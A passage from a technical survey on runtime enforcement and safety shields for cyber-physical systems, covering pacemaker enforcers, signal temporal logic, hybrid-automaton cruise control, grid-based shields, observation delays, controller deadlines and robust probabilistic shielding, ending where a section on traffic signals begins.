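Suppose a car must stay more than 10 metres behind the car ahead, which drives at a steady 13.9 m/s. At one sensor reading, the gap is 10.1 metres, and the car is driving at 15.1 m/s and braking at 3 m/s². At the next reading, one second later, the gap is 10.4 metres. Both readings satisfy the requirement, but the gap shrinks to less than 9.9 metres between them.

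Whether an enforcer can handle such a violation depends on its model of time. The hot-water tank's shield counts ticks, so its model doesn't represent anything between two readings. Timed automata and signal temporal logic allow events at any real-valued time. Hybrid automata add equations of motion, which an enforcer can use to calculate the gap at every moment until the next reading.

### A pacemaker that counts milliseconds

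A pacemaker treats a heart that beats too slowly. It senses natural contractions of the upper chambers (the atria) and the lower chambers (the ventricles), and stimulates a chamber if no natural contraction comes in time. Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2017), in *Runtime Enforcement of Cyber-Physical Systems*, placed an enforcer between a pacemaker program and a simulated heart. They enforced five requirements, in which a "beat" can be natural or stimulated:

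- The pacemaker never stimulates the atria and the ventricles at the same time.
- A ventricular beat follows each atrial beat within a fixed time.
- An atrial beat follows each ventricular beat within a fixed time.
- Two ventricular beats are at least a minimum time apart.
- Two ventricular beats are at most a maximum time apart.

The team writes these requirements as *discrete timed automata*, which work like ordinary timed automata except that their clocks hold whole numbers and advance by one at each tick. With a tick of 1 millisecond, a limit of 150 milliseconds becomes 150 ticks. The enforcer only has to count ticks, so it doesn't need zones of clock values.

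The enforcer works in both directions, and each tick has four steps:

1. The enforcer reads the heart's signals. If no continuation could satisfy the requirement after these signals, it changes them.
2. The pacemaker receives the signals, possibly changed, and computes its commands.
3. The enforcer checks the commands together with the signals from step 1, and changes the commands if necessary.
4. The heart receives the commands.

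The pacemaker can't respond before it has its inputs, so the enforcer must finalize the inputs without knowing the commands. Pinisetty and colleagues call this condition *causality*. In step 1, the enforcer accepts a set of signals as long as at least one command would still be allowed with them.

One of the paper's examples has an input A and a command B. The two must alternate, starting with A, and never occur in the same tick. Each B must come within 5 ticks of the A before it. In the table, 1 means the signal is present.

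| Tick | A from the machine | A passed to the controller | B from the controller | B passed to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The enforcer removes the first B because no A has come yet, and the second because it coincides with an A. At ticks 3 and 4, it hides A from the controller, because a second A must not come before a B.

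### Changing what the sensors report

Hiding an input makes sense if the input is false or if the controller should ignore it. Pinisetty and colleagues mention attackers who feed false signals to a drone, and a driver who presses the brake and the cruise button together. In the second case, the enforcer passes the brake signal to the controller and hides the cruise signal.

Hiding a natural heartbeat, however, doesn't undo it. Suppose two ventricular beats must be at least 500 milliseconds apart, and the ventricles contract at 0 milliseconds and again, on their own, at 400. The second beat violates the requirement, so the enforcer hides it from the pacemaker. If the pacemaker then stimulates the ventricles at 510, the beats are 510 milliseconds apart in the edited record, but the stimulated beat actually comes 110 milliseconds after the hidden one.

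Editing inputs also changes which requirements are enforceable. Pinisetty and colleagues prove that an enforcer exists exactly when an accepting state remains reachable from every state that isn't already a violation. Checking this condition is much easier than solving a game against the environment, because the enforcer chooses the environment's moves as well as the controller's.

For the valve with R1 and R2, such an enforcer would let the controller open the valve 8 seconds into an alarm. Transparency requires this because the alarm might clear. When R1 and R2 conflict two seconds later, the enforcer can satisfy both by changing the alarm reading to "clear", even though the water is still above the sensor.

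Pinisetty and colleagues point out that the enforcer never changes inputs if the requirement concerns only outputs. The ban on stimulating both chambers at once concerns only outputs, but R2 does not. For requirements that depend on real events in the environment, engineers still need the winning region of the game in which those events are uncontrollable.

### What rounding to ticks costs

Pinisetty and colleagues convert a time limit into ticks by dividing it by the length of a tick and rounding up or down, so the rounded limit differs from the original by less than one tick. These errors don't accumulate, because the clocks restart for each new interval.

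The direction of rounding matters if the requirement has no tolerance. At 0.4 seconds per tick, the valve's 3-second minimum is 7.5 ticks. Rounding down to 7 would let the valve close after 2.8 seconds and violate R1, while rounding up to 8 gives 3.2 seconds. For a deadline, rounding down is the safe choice.

The pacemaker's specification allows errors of up to 5 milliseconds either way, so an error of less than 1 millisecond is acceptable. However, the proof covers only the error from rounding the limits. The enforcer can also detect a natural beat almost a millisecond late if the beat comes just after a tick. Together, the two errors can approach 2 milliseconds, which is still within the tolerance.

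Both figures depend on every tick lasting 1 millisecond, so the heart model, the pacemaker and the enforcer must all finish computing within that time. In the team's simulations, the slowest reaction without an enforcer took 0.583 milliseconds, and adding enforcers changed this by less than about 0.5%. Because the team treated the heart and the pacemaker as black boxes, 0.583 milliseconds is the longest time they observed, not a proven maximum.

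Pinisetty and colleagues measured how much running time enforcement added over 100,000 ticks on an 800 MHz ARM processor, averaging ten runs. With a detailed heart model, enforcing a single requirement increased the running time by 0.67% to 1.42%, and enforcing the two deadlines between atrial and ventricular beats together increased it by 4.61%. With a simpler heart model, the increases ranged from 6.59% to 25.02%, mainly because that model takes only about a tenth as long to run. In all these tests, enforcement added between 0.3 and 2.4 microseconds of running time per 1,000-microsecond tick.

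These results show that a tick-based enforcer can be fast enough for millisecond timing. The pacemaker program was an ordinary one that followed a published specification, so the results don't show how such an enforcer would affect a learned controller.

Shorter ticks reduce the errors but don't remove them. If two events fall within the same tick, the model doesn't record which came first. If a signal crosses a limit and returns between two readings, as with the gap between the two cars, the readings don't show the crossing.

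### From a signal to a list of events

*Runtime Enforcement of CPS against Signal Temporal Logic* (Su, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) avoids ticks by recording the moments when something relevant changes. (CPS are cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under computer control.) The enforcer receives real-valued signals, such as speed or voltage, and alters their values so that a Signal Temporal Logic (STL) formula holds.

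The main operator in these formulas is *until*. The formula p₁ U[4,5] p₂ requires p₂ to be true at some moment between 4 and 5 seconds, and p₁ to be true from the start up to and including that moment. In the paper's main example, p₁ means that the signal x₁ is at least 0.7, and p₂ means that the signal x₂ is at least 0.5.

The enforcer first converts the signals into a timed word. It creates an event whenever p₁ or p₂ becomes true or false, at time 0, and at both ends of the interval, here 4 and 5. Neither condition changes between consecutive events, so the word contains everything needed to evaluate the formula. The event at time 0 is necessary because a signal may violate a condition from the beginning, and the enforcer would otherwise have no event to respond to until the first change.

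A *timed transducer*, a timed automaton with an output on each transition, then reads this word. Here, each output is either "pass" or an instruction to make a particular condition true.

| Time | x₁ ≥ 0.7? | x₂ ≥ 0.5? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | yes | raise x₁ |
| 0.5 | yes | yes | pass |
| 1.2 | yes | no | pass |
| 2.2 | no | no | raise x₁ |
| 3.2 | yes | no | pass |
| 4.0 | yes | no | pass |
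| 4.5 | no | no | raise x₁ |
| 4.7 | no | yes | raise x₁ |

At time 0, x₁ is 0.5, so the enforcer raises it to 0.7, the closest value that satisfies p₁. x₁ must stay at 0.7 or above until the next event for the formula to hold. The values of x₂ before 4 seconds don't matter. At 4.7 seconds, x₂ satisfies its condition and the enforcer raises x₁ again, which makes the formula true. The transducer then lets everything through. If x₂ had still been too low at 5 seconds, the output would have been an instruction to raise x₂.

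To find the closest value, the program solves a small optimisation problem that minimises the distance from the original value while leaving the other conditions in the formula as they are. With a strict limit such as "below 10", there is no closest permitted value, so the program has to use a nearby one, such as 9.99.

Su and colleagues tested the method on three requirements for autonomous vehicles:

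- The speed reaches 0 between 5 and 10 seconds and doesn't exceed 30 before then.
- The charging current stays below 10 from 2 to 10 seconds, unless the voltage reaches 4.2 first.
- The wheel signal and the motor signal each satisfy a requirement like the first.

Each test signal contained between 2 and 20 violations. A Python prototype processed a whole signal in 0.077 to 0.339 milliseconds, or roughly 6 to 12 microseconds per event. The computation is fast, but the tests didn't include a controller that responds to the altered values.

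Continuous time is also partly an idealisation, because a computer reads its sensors at intervals. A real implementation can therefore miss a brief crossing of a limit, just as a tick-based enforcer can. Su and colleagues suggest treating a signal as having reached a limit slightly before it does, which gives the enforcer time to act. The margin has to be larger than the most the signal can change between two readings.

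### Minimal changes and an unknown future

Su and colleagues require the enforcer to be sound and transparent, and to change a signal that violates the formula as little as possible. They measure a change by the largest difference between the original and altered signals at any time. Finding the smallest change therefore requires the whole signal, but the enforcer has to choose its changes while the signal is still arriving.

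Two speed signals show why this is impossible in general. Under the first requirement above, the speed must reach 0 between 5 and 10 seconds and stay at or below 30 until then. Both signals start at 20, dip to 1 at 6 seconds and climb to 25 by 8 seconds. The first signal then falls to 0 at 9 seconds, while the second stays at 25.

The first signal satisfies the formula, so the enforcer must not change it. The second violates the formula, and the smallest repair is to lower the dip at 6 seconds from 1 to 0. But the two signals are identical through 6 seconds, so the enforcer has no basis for leaving the dip alone in one case and changing it in the other.

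The transducer leaves the dip unchanged and waits. For the second signal, it then has to change the speed from 25 to 0 at the 10-second deadline, a change of 25 where 1 would have been enough. The paper claims all three conditions in its theorem, but it argues for the smallest change one event at a time. This doesn't affect soundness or transparency. The problem doesn't arise for a limit that applies at every moment of a fixed interval, because each correction is then necessary whatever happens later.

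A more practical difficulty is that a formula about signals doesn't specify how quickly the machine can respond. The enforcer can change a speed command from 25 to 0 instantly, but the car needs time to slow down. In the opening example, the method would detect when the gap reaches 10 metres, but by then the cars are too close for any command to prevent the violation.

The method also covers only some formulas. According to Su and colleagues' conference slides, the enforcer makes a formula true only as evaluated from time 0, over a bounded period, and one temporal operator may not contain another. R1 applies to every opening of the valve, so it needs an "always" operator around its three-second condition, and the enforcer can't handle R1 yet. Su and colleagues describe continuous enforcement as future work and acknowledge that machines may need it.

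### Adding the equations of motion

A *hybrid automaton* extends a timed automaton with physical quantities. Each location, or *mode*, has differential equations that determine how these quantities change. A clock is the special case of a quantity that grows by one every second. A mode can also have an *invariant*, a condition that must hold for as long as the automaton stays there. For a car in acceleration mode, the equations might be

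gap′ = v_f − v and v′ = a,

where v_f is the speed of the car ahead, v the car's own speed and a its acceleration. The invariant might require a gap of at least 100 metres.

Sarwar and colleagues use such an automaton for the cruise-control enforcer mentioned earlier, which must keep the gap above 10 metres. The automaton has five driving modes and a trap location for violations. To choose the modes' limits, the team calculated a safe speed for each distance:

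V_safe = √(V_f² + 2K(d − 10)),

where V_f is the front car's speed, d the gap and K the braking limit. They then divided the resulting curve into four ranges and determined which commands each range allows.

The controller issues one command a second, which may be to continue as before. The enforcer can delay or drop these commands and insert its own at any moment between them. In the example, the car starts 95 metres behind the front car at 10 m/s.

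| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Controller's command | What the car receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 98.9 | 10.0 | accelerate | continue as before |
| 1.29 | 100.0 | 10.0 | none | accelerate, held since 1.00 |
| 3.00 | 104.7 | 12.7 | accelerate | accelerate |
| 5.22 | 100.0 | 19.4 | none | cruise, inserted |
| 6.00 | 95.6 | 19.4 | cruise | cruise |
| 9.00 | 79.2 | 19.4 | accelerate | continue as before |
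| 10.67 | 70.0 | 19.4 | none | decelerate, inserted |

At first the front car is faster, so the gap grows and reaches the 100 metres required for acceleration at 1.29 seconds. The car then speeds up until it is closing in on the front car. At 5 seconds the gap is 101.1 metres, the speed 18.7 m/s and the acceleration 3 m/s². After another s seconds, the gap will be about

101.1 − 4.8s − 1.5s²,

which falls to 100 metres at s = 0.22. The enforcer can therefore insert *cruise* at 5.22 seconds without waiting for the reading at 6. A tick-based enforcer would have had to act at 5 or 6 seconds.

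Without the enforcer, the same commands eventually bring the gap below 10 metres. With it, the gap is still 55.6 metres at 15 seconds, when the car is driving only slightly faster than the one ahead. The enforcer is far stricter than the requirement. At 19.4 m/s, a car that can brake at 3 m/s² closes the gap by about 5 metres before it matches the front car's speed, so it could have waited to brake until the gap was about 15 metres. The enforcer made it slow down at 70 metres because the automaton doesn't permit cruising below that distance. The enforcer preserves every command that the automaton allows, but many of the commands it blocks would have been safe.

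### What the cruise-control example leaves open

The commands in this example come from a fixed list, so the controller doesn't react when the enforcer overrides it. A learned controller would observe that the car had stopped accelerating at 5.22 seconds and might request more speed at every later tick. The enforcer could drop those requests too, but the example doesn't show how the car would then drive.

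The calculation between ticks also relies on the earlier assumption that the front car keeps a constant speed. If the front car starts braking at 8 m/s² just after a reading, the gap one second later is 4 metres smaller than predicted. This error hardly matters when the gap is 70 metres, but it would cause a violation close to the 10-metre limit.

New measurements at each tick would at least stop the error from growing. In Sarwar and colleagues' definition, the enforcer receives these measurements, but their published algorithm reads the surroundings only once, before its main loop begins. An implementation for a real road would have to move this step into the loop.

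The enforcer took an average of 4.67 milliseconds per event on a laptop-class processor. That leaves plenty of time when there is one event a second, but it would take up almost half of each tick in a controller with a 10-millisecond tick, and some events could take longer than the average. The calculation can also become much harder. No algorithm can decide which states are reachable for hybrid automata in general, so Sarwar and colleagues restrict their method to classes where reachability is decidable.

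### When switching takes the place of waiting

Sarwar and colleagues also give a condition for deciding whether a hybrid automaton is enforceable. From every state that respects the invariant of its mode, some command must lead to a state that also respects the invariant of its mode. The proof that their algorithm is correct relies on this condition.

But every mode also has a *stutter* command, which is always available and leaves the state unchanged. Because this command keeps any permitted state permitted, the condition, taken literally, holds for every automaton of this kind. For example, a tank that fills steadily, must not exceed 100 litres and has no command to close its valve satisfies the condition, although it is certain to overflow.

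Excluding the stutter command would fix this case but not a similar one. Suppose the tank has two modes, slow filling and fast filling, and the enforcer can switch between them at any time. At exactly 100 litres, a switch command is still available, but neither mode allows any time to pass without a violation. The algorithm would switch whenever it detected that the current mode's invariant was about to fail, so it would switch back and forth endlessly at the same instant.

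Asarin and colleagues excluded such behaviour from timed games by requiring every cycle of transitions to take time. An enforceability condition for hybrid automata would need a similar rule requiring that the enforcer be able to keep the machine safe while time continues to pass. In the cruise-control example, slowing down achieves this if it starts early enough, because the gap stops shrinking once the car is no faster than the one ahead. Finding the states from which slowing down still works means solving another game, one that includes physical motion.

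### Shields on a grid

A program can't examine every possible combination of gap and speed, but it can divide them into a finite number of cells. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues build shields for learned controllers from such a grid. The controller acts at regular intervals, and the construction has four steps:

1. Divide the range of each quantity into intervals. Each combination of intervals is a cell.
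2. For each cell and each command, find all the cells that the machine could be in at the next tick.
3. Remove the cells that contain a violation and work backwards from them, as in other safety games.
4. For each remaining cell, allow the commands that can lead only to remaining cells.

The shield treats all points in a cell alike, so it allows a command only if the command is safe from everywhere in the cell. With large cells, it therefore blocks more commands that would be safe from the system's actual state. Smaller cells reduce this problem but greatly increase the number of cells. Dividing each of four quantities into 100 intervals already gives 100 million cells, so compact storage is important.

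The guarantee depends on step 2. For example, in one cell the gap is between 20 and 21 metres and the speed is between 16 and 17 m/s, with the front car at 13.9 m/s. If the car brakes at 3 m/s² for one second, the gap at the next tick lies between 18.4 and 20.4 metres, which spans three distance intervals. A simulation from the middle of the cell ends at 19.4 metres and reaches only one of them. If the car would be unsafe in one of the other two, the shield might allow a command that it should block.

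Simulating from the four corners of the cell gives all three intervals. This works because the next gap is a linear function of the present gap and speed, so its largest and smallest values occur at corners. For a bouncing ball, the extreme outcomes may come from points inside the cell, because a small difference in height can determine whether the ball hits the floor before the next tick.

Exact shields for such machines are generally too hard to compute, so Brorholt and colleagues run simulations from systematically chosen points in each cell. They acknowledge that this can't guarantee safety, because the samples may miss a cell that the machine can reach. They then run the shielded controllers in simulation and report strong statistical evidence of safety. This evidence has the same limits as any test result. A retrained controller may also spend more time in cells where the samples missed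 something, so the earlier runs are weaker evidence of its safety.

Calculating bounds for the whole cell instead of sampling it would restore the proof. The bounds may be wider than necessary, which makes the shield more cautious, but they must include every state the machine can reach, both at the next tick and between ticks. In the opening example, a program that compared only the two readings would have accepted a gap of 10.1 metres followed by one of 10.4.

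## Late observations, late commands and wrong models

A shield with exact bounds can still fail because its proof assumes that the shield has accurate information about the machine's current state, that every command arrives on time and takes effect at once, and that the machine moves as the model allows. Sensors, networks, processors and valves all add delays. Engineers can include these delays in the model and prove the requirement again, but only if they know the longest delay that can occur. For a neural network's computing time, they often have only measurements, which may not include the longest delay.

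### Shields that see the past

If a car's camera data is 1.5 seconds old, a pedestrian who moves at 2 metres a second may be 3 metres from her position in that data. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, build shields that remain safe under such delays.

Suppose each observation arrives δ ticks late. At tick n, the shield has the state at tick n − δ and the δ commands sent since then, but no information about what the environment has done in the meantime. The game state must therefore include both the last observed state and a queue of those commands. From these, the shield computes every state the machine could be in now. It may allow a command only if a single strategy for choosing later commands can keep the requirement satisfied from all of these states.

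This leaves fewer safe commands, and sometimes none. If the pedestrian could be on either side of the lane by now, swerving right is safe in one case and swerving left in the other. A shield with current information could choose the safe swerve, but with late information neither swerve is sure to be safe, so the shield has to make the car brake earlier.

The queue also enlarges the game. One of the team's driving games has about 1.1 million states and three commands (accelerate, brake and coast), so a three-tick delay allows up to 27 queues per state. To limit this growth, the algorithm solves the game with no delay, then with a delay of one tick, then two, and discards the losing states each time. This works because a state that is lost under a short delay is also lost under a longer one. In the worst case, the work still grows exponentially with the delay.

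When a post-shield has to replace a command, it scores each safe alternative, for example by the number of steps to the nearest violation, averaged over the possible states. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) also presents the method for pre-shields, which need no scoring rule because the controller chooses among the safe commands.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in the driving simulator CARLA, with half-second ticks. The driver was CARLA's own program, altered to drive recklessly, rather than a trained policy. At an intersection without signals, the shield prevented a collision with another car in every scenario tested. With longer delays it braked earlier and for longer. It also switched on and off several times in a run, because the worst case it was designed for often didn't happen. Computing the shield took 13 seconds for a delay of one tick and 167 seconds for three.

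In a second test, the car had to drive at no more than 2 m/s when a pedestrian was within 5 metres ahead. Occasionally the shield had no safe command left, which the team attributes to rounding errors in the game's grid. The car still met the requirement in the test, but the proof didn't cover those moments.

The team measured how much performance dropped in a simpler grid world, where a robot collected treasures while a child chased it. The robot's average score over 2,000 steps fell from 42.5 without delay to 26.8 with a delay of three ticks, and the number of interventions rose from 91 to 122.

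### The valve with delays

The same reasoning gives a condition for the valve. As before, the valve must stay open for at least h seconds (R1) and be closed from d seconds after an alarm onward (R2). Let an alarm take δ seconds to reach the enforcer, and a command take ℓ seconds to move the valve. Suppose the enforcer sends *open* at time 0 and has received no alarm.

1. The valve opens at ℓ, so R1 keeps it open until at least ℓ + h.
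2. The enforcer knows only of alarms that began by −δ, and another may have begun just after that.
3. In that case, R2 requires the valve to be closed from about d − δ.
4. The enforcer can satisfy both requirements only if ℓ + h ≤ d − δ.

Opening can therefore be safe only if

h + δ + ℓ ≤ d.

With h = 3, d = 10, δ = 1 and ℓ = 2, the left side is 6, which leaves 4 seconds to spare. If the enforcer knows of an alarm, it can still safely open the valve until the alarm is 5 seconds old, as found earlier for a valve that takes 2 seconds to shut, but that is now only 4 seconds after the enforcer learns of the alarm.

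With δ = 3 and ℓ = 5, the left side is 11, and opening is never safe. For example, if the enforcer sends *open* at 0, an alarm that began at −2.9 reaches it at 0.1. The valve opens at 5 and has to stay open until 8, but R2 requires it to be closed from 7.1. The enforcer detects the conflict almost 5 seconds before the valve opens, but it can't cancel the command.

These figures assume that ℓ is constant. If the valve's response time varies between 0 and ℓ seconds and the enforcer can't observe the valve's position, the condition tightens to h + δ + 2ℓ ≤ d. The valve may open as late as ℓ and then close instantly, so the enforcer can't send *close* before ℓ + h. Closing may also take ℓ seconds, so the valve may shut as late as 2ℓ + h. With δ = 1, the longest acceptable ℓ falls from 6 seconds to 3. Engineers may therefore prefer a constant delay to one that is usually shorter but unpredictable.

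### When no command arrives

A learned controller can also cause a violation by taking too long to compute its next command. Checking commands doesn't prevent this, because no command has arrived yet. *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (de Niza, Andersson and Moreno) therefore distinguishes two components. A *logical enforcer* checks each command and replaces it if it is unsafe. A *temporal enforcer* sends a simple safe command if the controller has produced none by the deadline.

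A program that runs too long can delay other programs on the same processor as well as its own command. The operating system prevents this by giving each program a time budget in every period. De Niza and colleagues divide this budget B into two parts,

B = C + E,

where C is the longest time the controller should need and E the longest time the temporal enforcer can need. If the controller hasn't finished after C, the operating system interrupts it and runs the enforcer. The controller may finish its computation in a later period, but its command then rests on old sensor data. Engineers have to decide in advance whether to use or discard such a command.

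The team tested both enforcers on a small drone that had to stay inside a virtual fence. A person flew it with a game controller, standing in for an unpredictable learned controller. The logical enforcer checked each movement with Z3, a program for solving logical formulas, but the team could not establish an upper limit on Z3's running time. When the logical enforcer's check took too long, the temporal enforcer made the drone hover, which kept it inside the fence.

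Hovering works as a default only if the drone can stop before it reaches the fence. The logical enforcer therefore has to keep the drone far enough inside the fence that hovering is still safe whenever a deadline passes.

### Fitting a large model into a control period

Computing time matters most for *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports 80 milliseconds for one computation on an RTX 4090 graphics card. According to *Acting While Understanding* (2026), communication typically adds 10 to 15 milliseconds if the model runs on a server. The cruise-control enforcer of Sarwar and colleagues took 4.7 milliseconds per event. These figures come from different systems, but their sum is a plausible budget for a 100-millisecond period.

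| Part of the period | Time |
|---|---|
| Communication with the server | 15 ms |
| Computing the command | 80 ms |
| Logical enforcer | 4.7 ms |
| Left for the temporal enforcer and everything else | 0.3 ms |

The budget barely fits, and none of its entries is a guaranteed maximum. Many robots also need commands more often than ten times a second. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) uses steps of 50 milliseconds and measures 150 milliseconds for the model π0.5 and 206 for SmolVLA. A robot that acts only at fixed steps can't use a command until the next step begins, so *FASTER* (2026) rounds the computing time up to whole steps:

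steps = ⌈computing time / step length⌉.

| Model | Computing time | Steps of 50 ms | Steps with 15 ms of communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 80 ms | 2 | 2 |
| π0.5 | 150 ms | 3 | 4 |
| SmolVLA | 206 ms | 5 | 5 |

To avoid gaps, these models predict a whole sequence of commands at once. The robot can stand still while the model computes the next sequence or carry on with the old one. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compares four ways to compensate for delays of up to 20 control steps. The most robust of the methods that involve training simulates delays during training and adds no computing time. Such training can make the robot perform better despite late commands, but it doesn't limit how late they can be.

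An enforcer for such a robot should check each command just before releasing it, using the latest observation. If it checked the whole sequence on arrival, it would be using older information for every later command.

Discarding late commands can also cause ordering errors. *DynamicVLA* (2026) skips every command whose intended time has passed when the sequence arrives. This is harmless if each command specifies a position, because the next command replaces it. But if computing the sequence takes three steps and its only *open gripper* command is among the first three, the gripper never opens. The next commands may then move the arm away while the gripper still holds the object.

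### Deadlines that depend on the machine's state

A temporal enforcer that acts at the end of every period uses the same deadline however close the machine is to danger. Malik (2026), in *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control*, calculates how long the machine can safely continue under its current controller. In his example, a car needs 20 milliseconds to compute a new control law, but the current one is certain to remain safe for only 19. A program that checks only whether the car is safe now would start the computation and finish too late.

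Malik starts from a function h(x) of the machine's state x that measures its distance from danger, with a minimum value h_min. If h decreases at a rate of at most α(h), the machine stays safe for at least

Φ(x) = ∫ ds / α(s), from h_min to h(x).

In this example, a car closes in on the car ahead at 5 m/s, can brake at 3 m/s² and must stay more than 10 metres behind it. If the front car keeps its speed, the gap shrinks by 5² / (2 × 3), or about 4.2 metres, during braking. The minimum for h is thus 14.2 metres, since braking at a smaller gap would be too late to keep the 10-metre distance. At a gap of 15.2 metres, Φ is the spare 1 metre divided by 5 m/s, or 0.2 seconds.

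The program checks Φ at intervals of Δt. Let L be the longest time needed to compute, transmit, verify and install a new controller.

- When Φ drops to L + 2Δt, the program requests a new controller. One interval earlier Φ was still above this value, so it is now above L + Δt, and more than Δt will remain when the new controller arrives.
- When Φ drops to Δt, the program switches to the fallback.

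With L = 100 milliseconds and Δt = 10, the car requests a new controller at a gap of 14.8 metres and brakes at 14.25.

Malik assumes that a neural network never exceeds L. If one does, the program still checks Φ at every interval and switches to the fallback in time, so the car brakes unnecessarily but doesn't violate the requirement. Safety depends more on his assumptions that switching takes no time and that the fallback works from every state in which the switch can occur.

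### Recovery deadlines for controllers that adapt

Some learned controllers can adapt to a fault if they have enough time. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, tested one that estimates during flight how an actuator has failed and compensates. On a simulated spacecraft, with faults within the range covered in training, it recovered from 97.8% of those that reversed an actuator's direction and 94.4% of those that changed its strength. A conventional controller that had no information about the faults recovered from none.

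A shield that switches permanently to a safe mode at the first sign of trouble would prevent such recoveries. Shojaei's shield accounts for the adaptation and uses a recovery deadline to catch a controller that fails to recover. With this deadline, the controller remained 94.5% autonomous.

Shojaei sets the deadline by *split conformal prediction*, a statistical method that works with any distribution. In its basic form, engineers record n recovery times in tests, sort them from shortest to longest and use the one at position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ as the deadline. With 99 tests and α = 0.05, this is the 95th time. If the next fault comes from the same distribution as the tests, the controller has at least a 95% chance of recovering by the deadline.

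This *coverage* limits how often the shield interrupts a controller that would have recovered, but it doesn't show that waiting is safe. If 95% of recoveries take less than 40 seconds but the safe mode works only during the first 25, a shield that waits for 40 seconds can lose the spacecraft. The 25-second limit has to come from a model of the machine. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) calculates a latest time for switching to a recovery mode, and its guarantee requires an accurate model of only that mode. Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, automate proofs that a safety switch checks the machine often enough and that the machine recovers within a fixed time. A shield should take over at the earlier of the two deadlines, even if that interrupts some recoveries.

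The 95% figure applies to one fault, so the chance that the controller meets the deadline in all of 20 independent faults is only about 36%. It is also an average over all the test sets that engineers might have collected, so the probability given the set they did collect may be lower. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) gives a stricter formula that accounts for this and requires at least 922 tests for 95% coverage with 99% confidence in the test set.

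Coverage also depends on future faults resembling the tested ones. A retrained version of Shojaei's controller recovered from only 57% to 67% of faults outside its training range, and quadrupling the data from within that range made the results worse. Changing the controller also changes the distribution. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers* handles this by adding a margin to the statistical limit, which works only if engineers can bound the effect of the change.

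A cruise-control filter illustrates the difference between calibration and safety. In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), one version of the filter kept 149 of 180 test episodes safe and another kept 170. The paper describes the better result as an empirical diagnostic rather than a guarantee.

### Shields for a set of possible models

A shield based on estimated probabilities is only as reliable as those estimates. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces each estimate with a set of values that the data supports. The shield must keep the probability of a violation at or below a limit p even if the worst values in these sets apply at every step.

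To do this, it keeps a *violation budget*, which starts at p. It allows a command only if the expected budget after the step, calculated with the worst-case outcome probabilities, is no more than the current budget. A violation counts as 1 in this calculation.

Take the valve with h = 3 and d = 2 again, where an alarm within a second of opening leads to a violation if it lasts. Suppose engineers have recorded 10,000 openings, 5 of them with such an alarm. Their best estimate of the probability is 0.05%, but with 99% confidence they can say only that it is at most about 0.13%. Write q for this upper value, y for the present budget and y′ for the budget after a successful opening. The shield allows the opening if it can choose a y′ of at least 0 such that

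q + (1 − q) y′ ≤ y.

With p = 1%, the first opening reduces the budget from 1% to about 0.87%. After seven openings, the remaining budget is too small for an eighth. A shield that relied on the estimate of 0.05% would allow 20 openings. If engineers had recorded 100,000 openings and 50 alarms, the upper value would be about 0.07% and the robust shield would allow 14 openings.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, for the given sets of probabilities, the shield permits exactly the safe policies. With more data, the sets shrink towards the true probabilities and the shield becomes less restrictive. In their experiments, shields built from single probability estimates could allow violations of the safety limit.

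If a true probability lies outside its set, the proof no longer applies. If the true value in the valve example were 0.5%, the probability of a violation over seven openings would be about 3.4% instead of at most 1%. The risk grows with the size of the error. The shield can't detect the error in a single run, because one early alarm is compatible with both 0.13% and 0.5%.

The true value can lie outside the set because the data was unrepresentative by chance, which the confidence level accounts for. It can also leave the set later, for example when somebody installs a stronger pump, and the confidence level doesn't cover this.

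Retraining the controller needn't invalidate the sets, because each one belongs to a particular state and command. But this holds only if the state includes everything that affects the outcome. The valve example leaves out the water level, so a retrained policy can still make early alarms more likely. Adding the water level to the state would solve this, but engineers would then need enough recorded valve openings at every level.

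### From ideal clocks to real processors

Finally, errors can arise when someone turns the enforcer's automaton into code. *From Timed Automata to Go* (2025) presents software that automatically generates Go programs from automata that engineers have verified with UPPAAL. A guard such as x ≥ 3 specifies when a transition may happen, but a program must also specify exactly when to carry it out. The software therefore first translates the automaton into an intermediate form that makes the passage of time explicit and removes ambiguities. It also adds monitors that check the timing limits during operation, because the generated code may have to work with older, unverified components. In a case study of an industrial control system, the generated program detected and mitigated timing violations caused by such components.

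In a timed automaton, clocks are exact and transitions take no time. On a processor, a timer may wake the program late because another program is running. This is harmless for R1, since the valve merely stays open a little longer, but it can violate R2. If the program can wake up to ε seconds late, the condition for opening the valve becomes

h + δ + ℓ + ε ≤ d,

and the enforcer has to schedule *close* earlier by ε. Inaccurate clocks can violate minimum times too. A clock that runs 0.01% fast reaches 3 seconds 0.3 milliseconds early, so the program should wait slightly longer than 3 seconds.

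A reliable value for ε is hard to find. An ordinary operating system doesn't guarantee one, and Go's automatic memory management can interrupt a program at moments the programmer doesn't choose. A monitor inside the same program would be interrupted too. For a hard deadline, engineers can add a separate hardware timer that closes the valve if the enforcer stops sending it regular signals. The timer must run out early enough for the valve to close by the deadline, but it must not close the valve before the 3 seconds of R1 are over.

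## Traffic signals and industrial plants

Traffic signals and industrial plants already run under timing rules that engineers worked out by hand, such as how long a green light must last or how soon a valve must close after a tank fills. If a learned controller takes over the decisions, an enforcer can use these rules as its specification.

### Phases, greens and clearance times

A signal controller switches a junction between *phases*. A phase sets the colour of every light so that the traffic flows with a green light don't conflict, or conflict only partly, as when cars turning left must yield to oncoming traffic. Several rules govern the changes:

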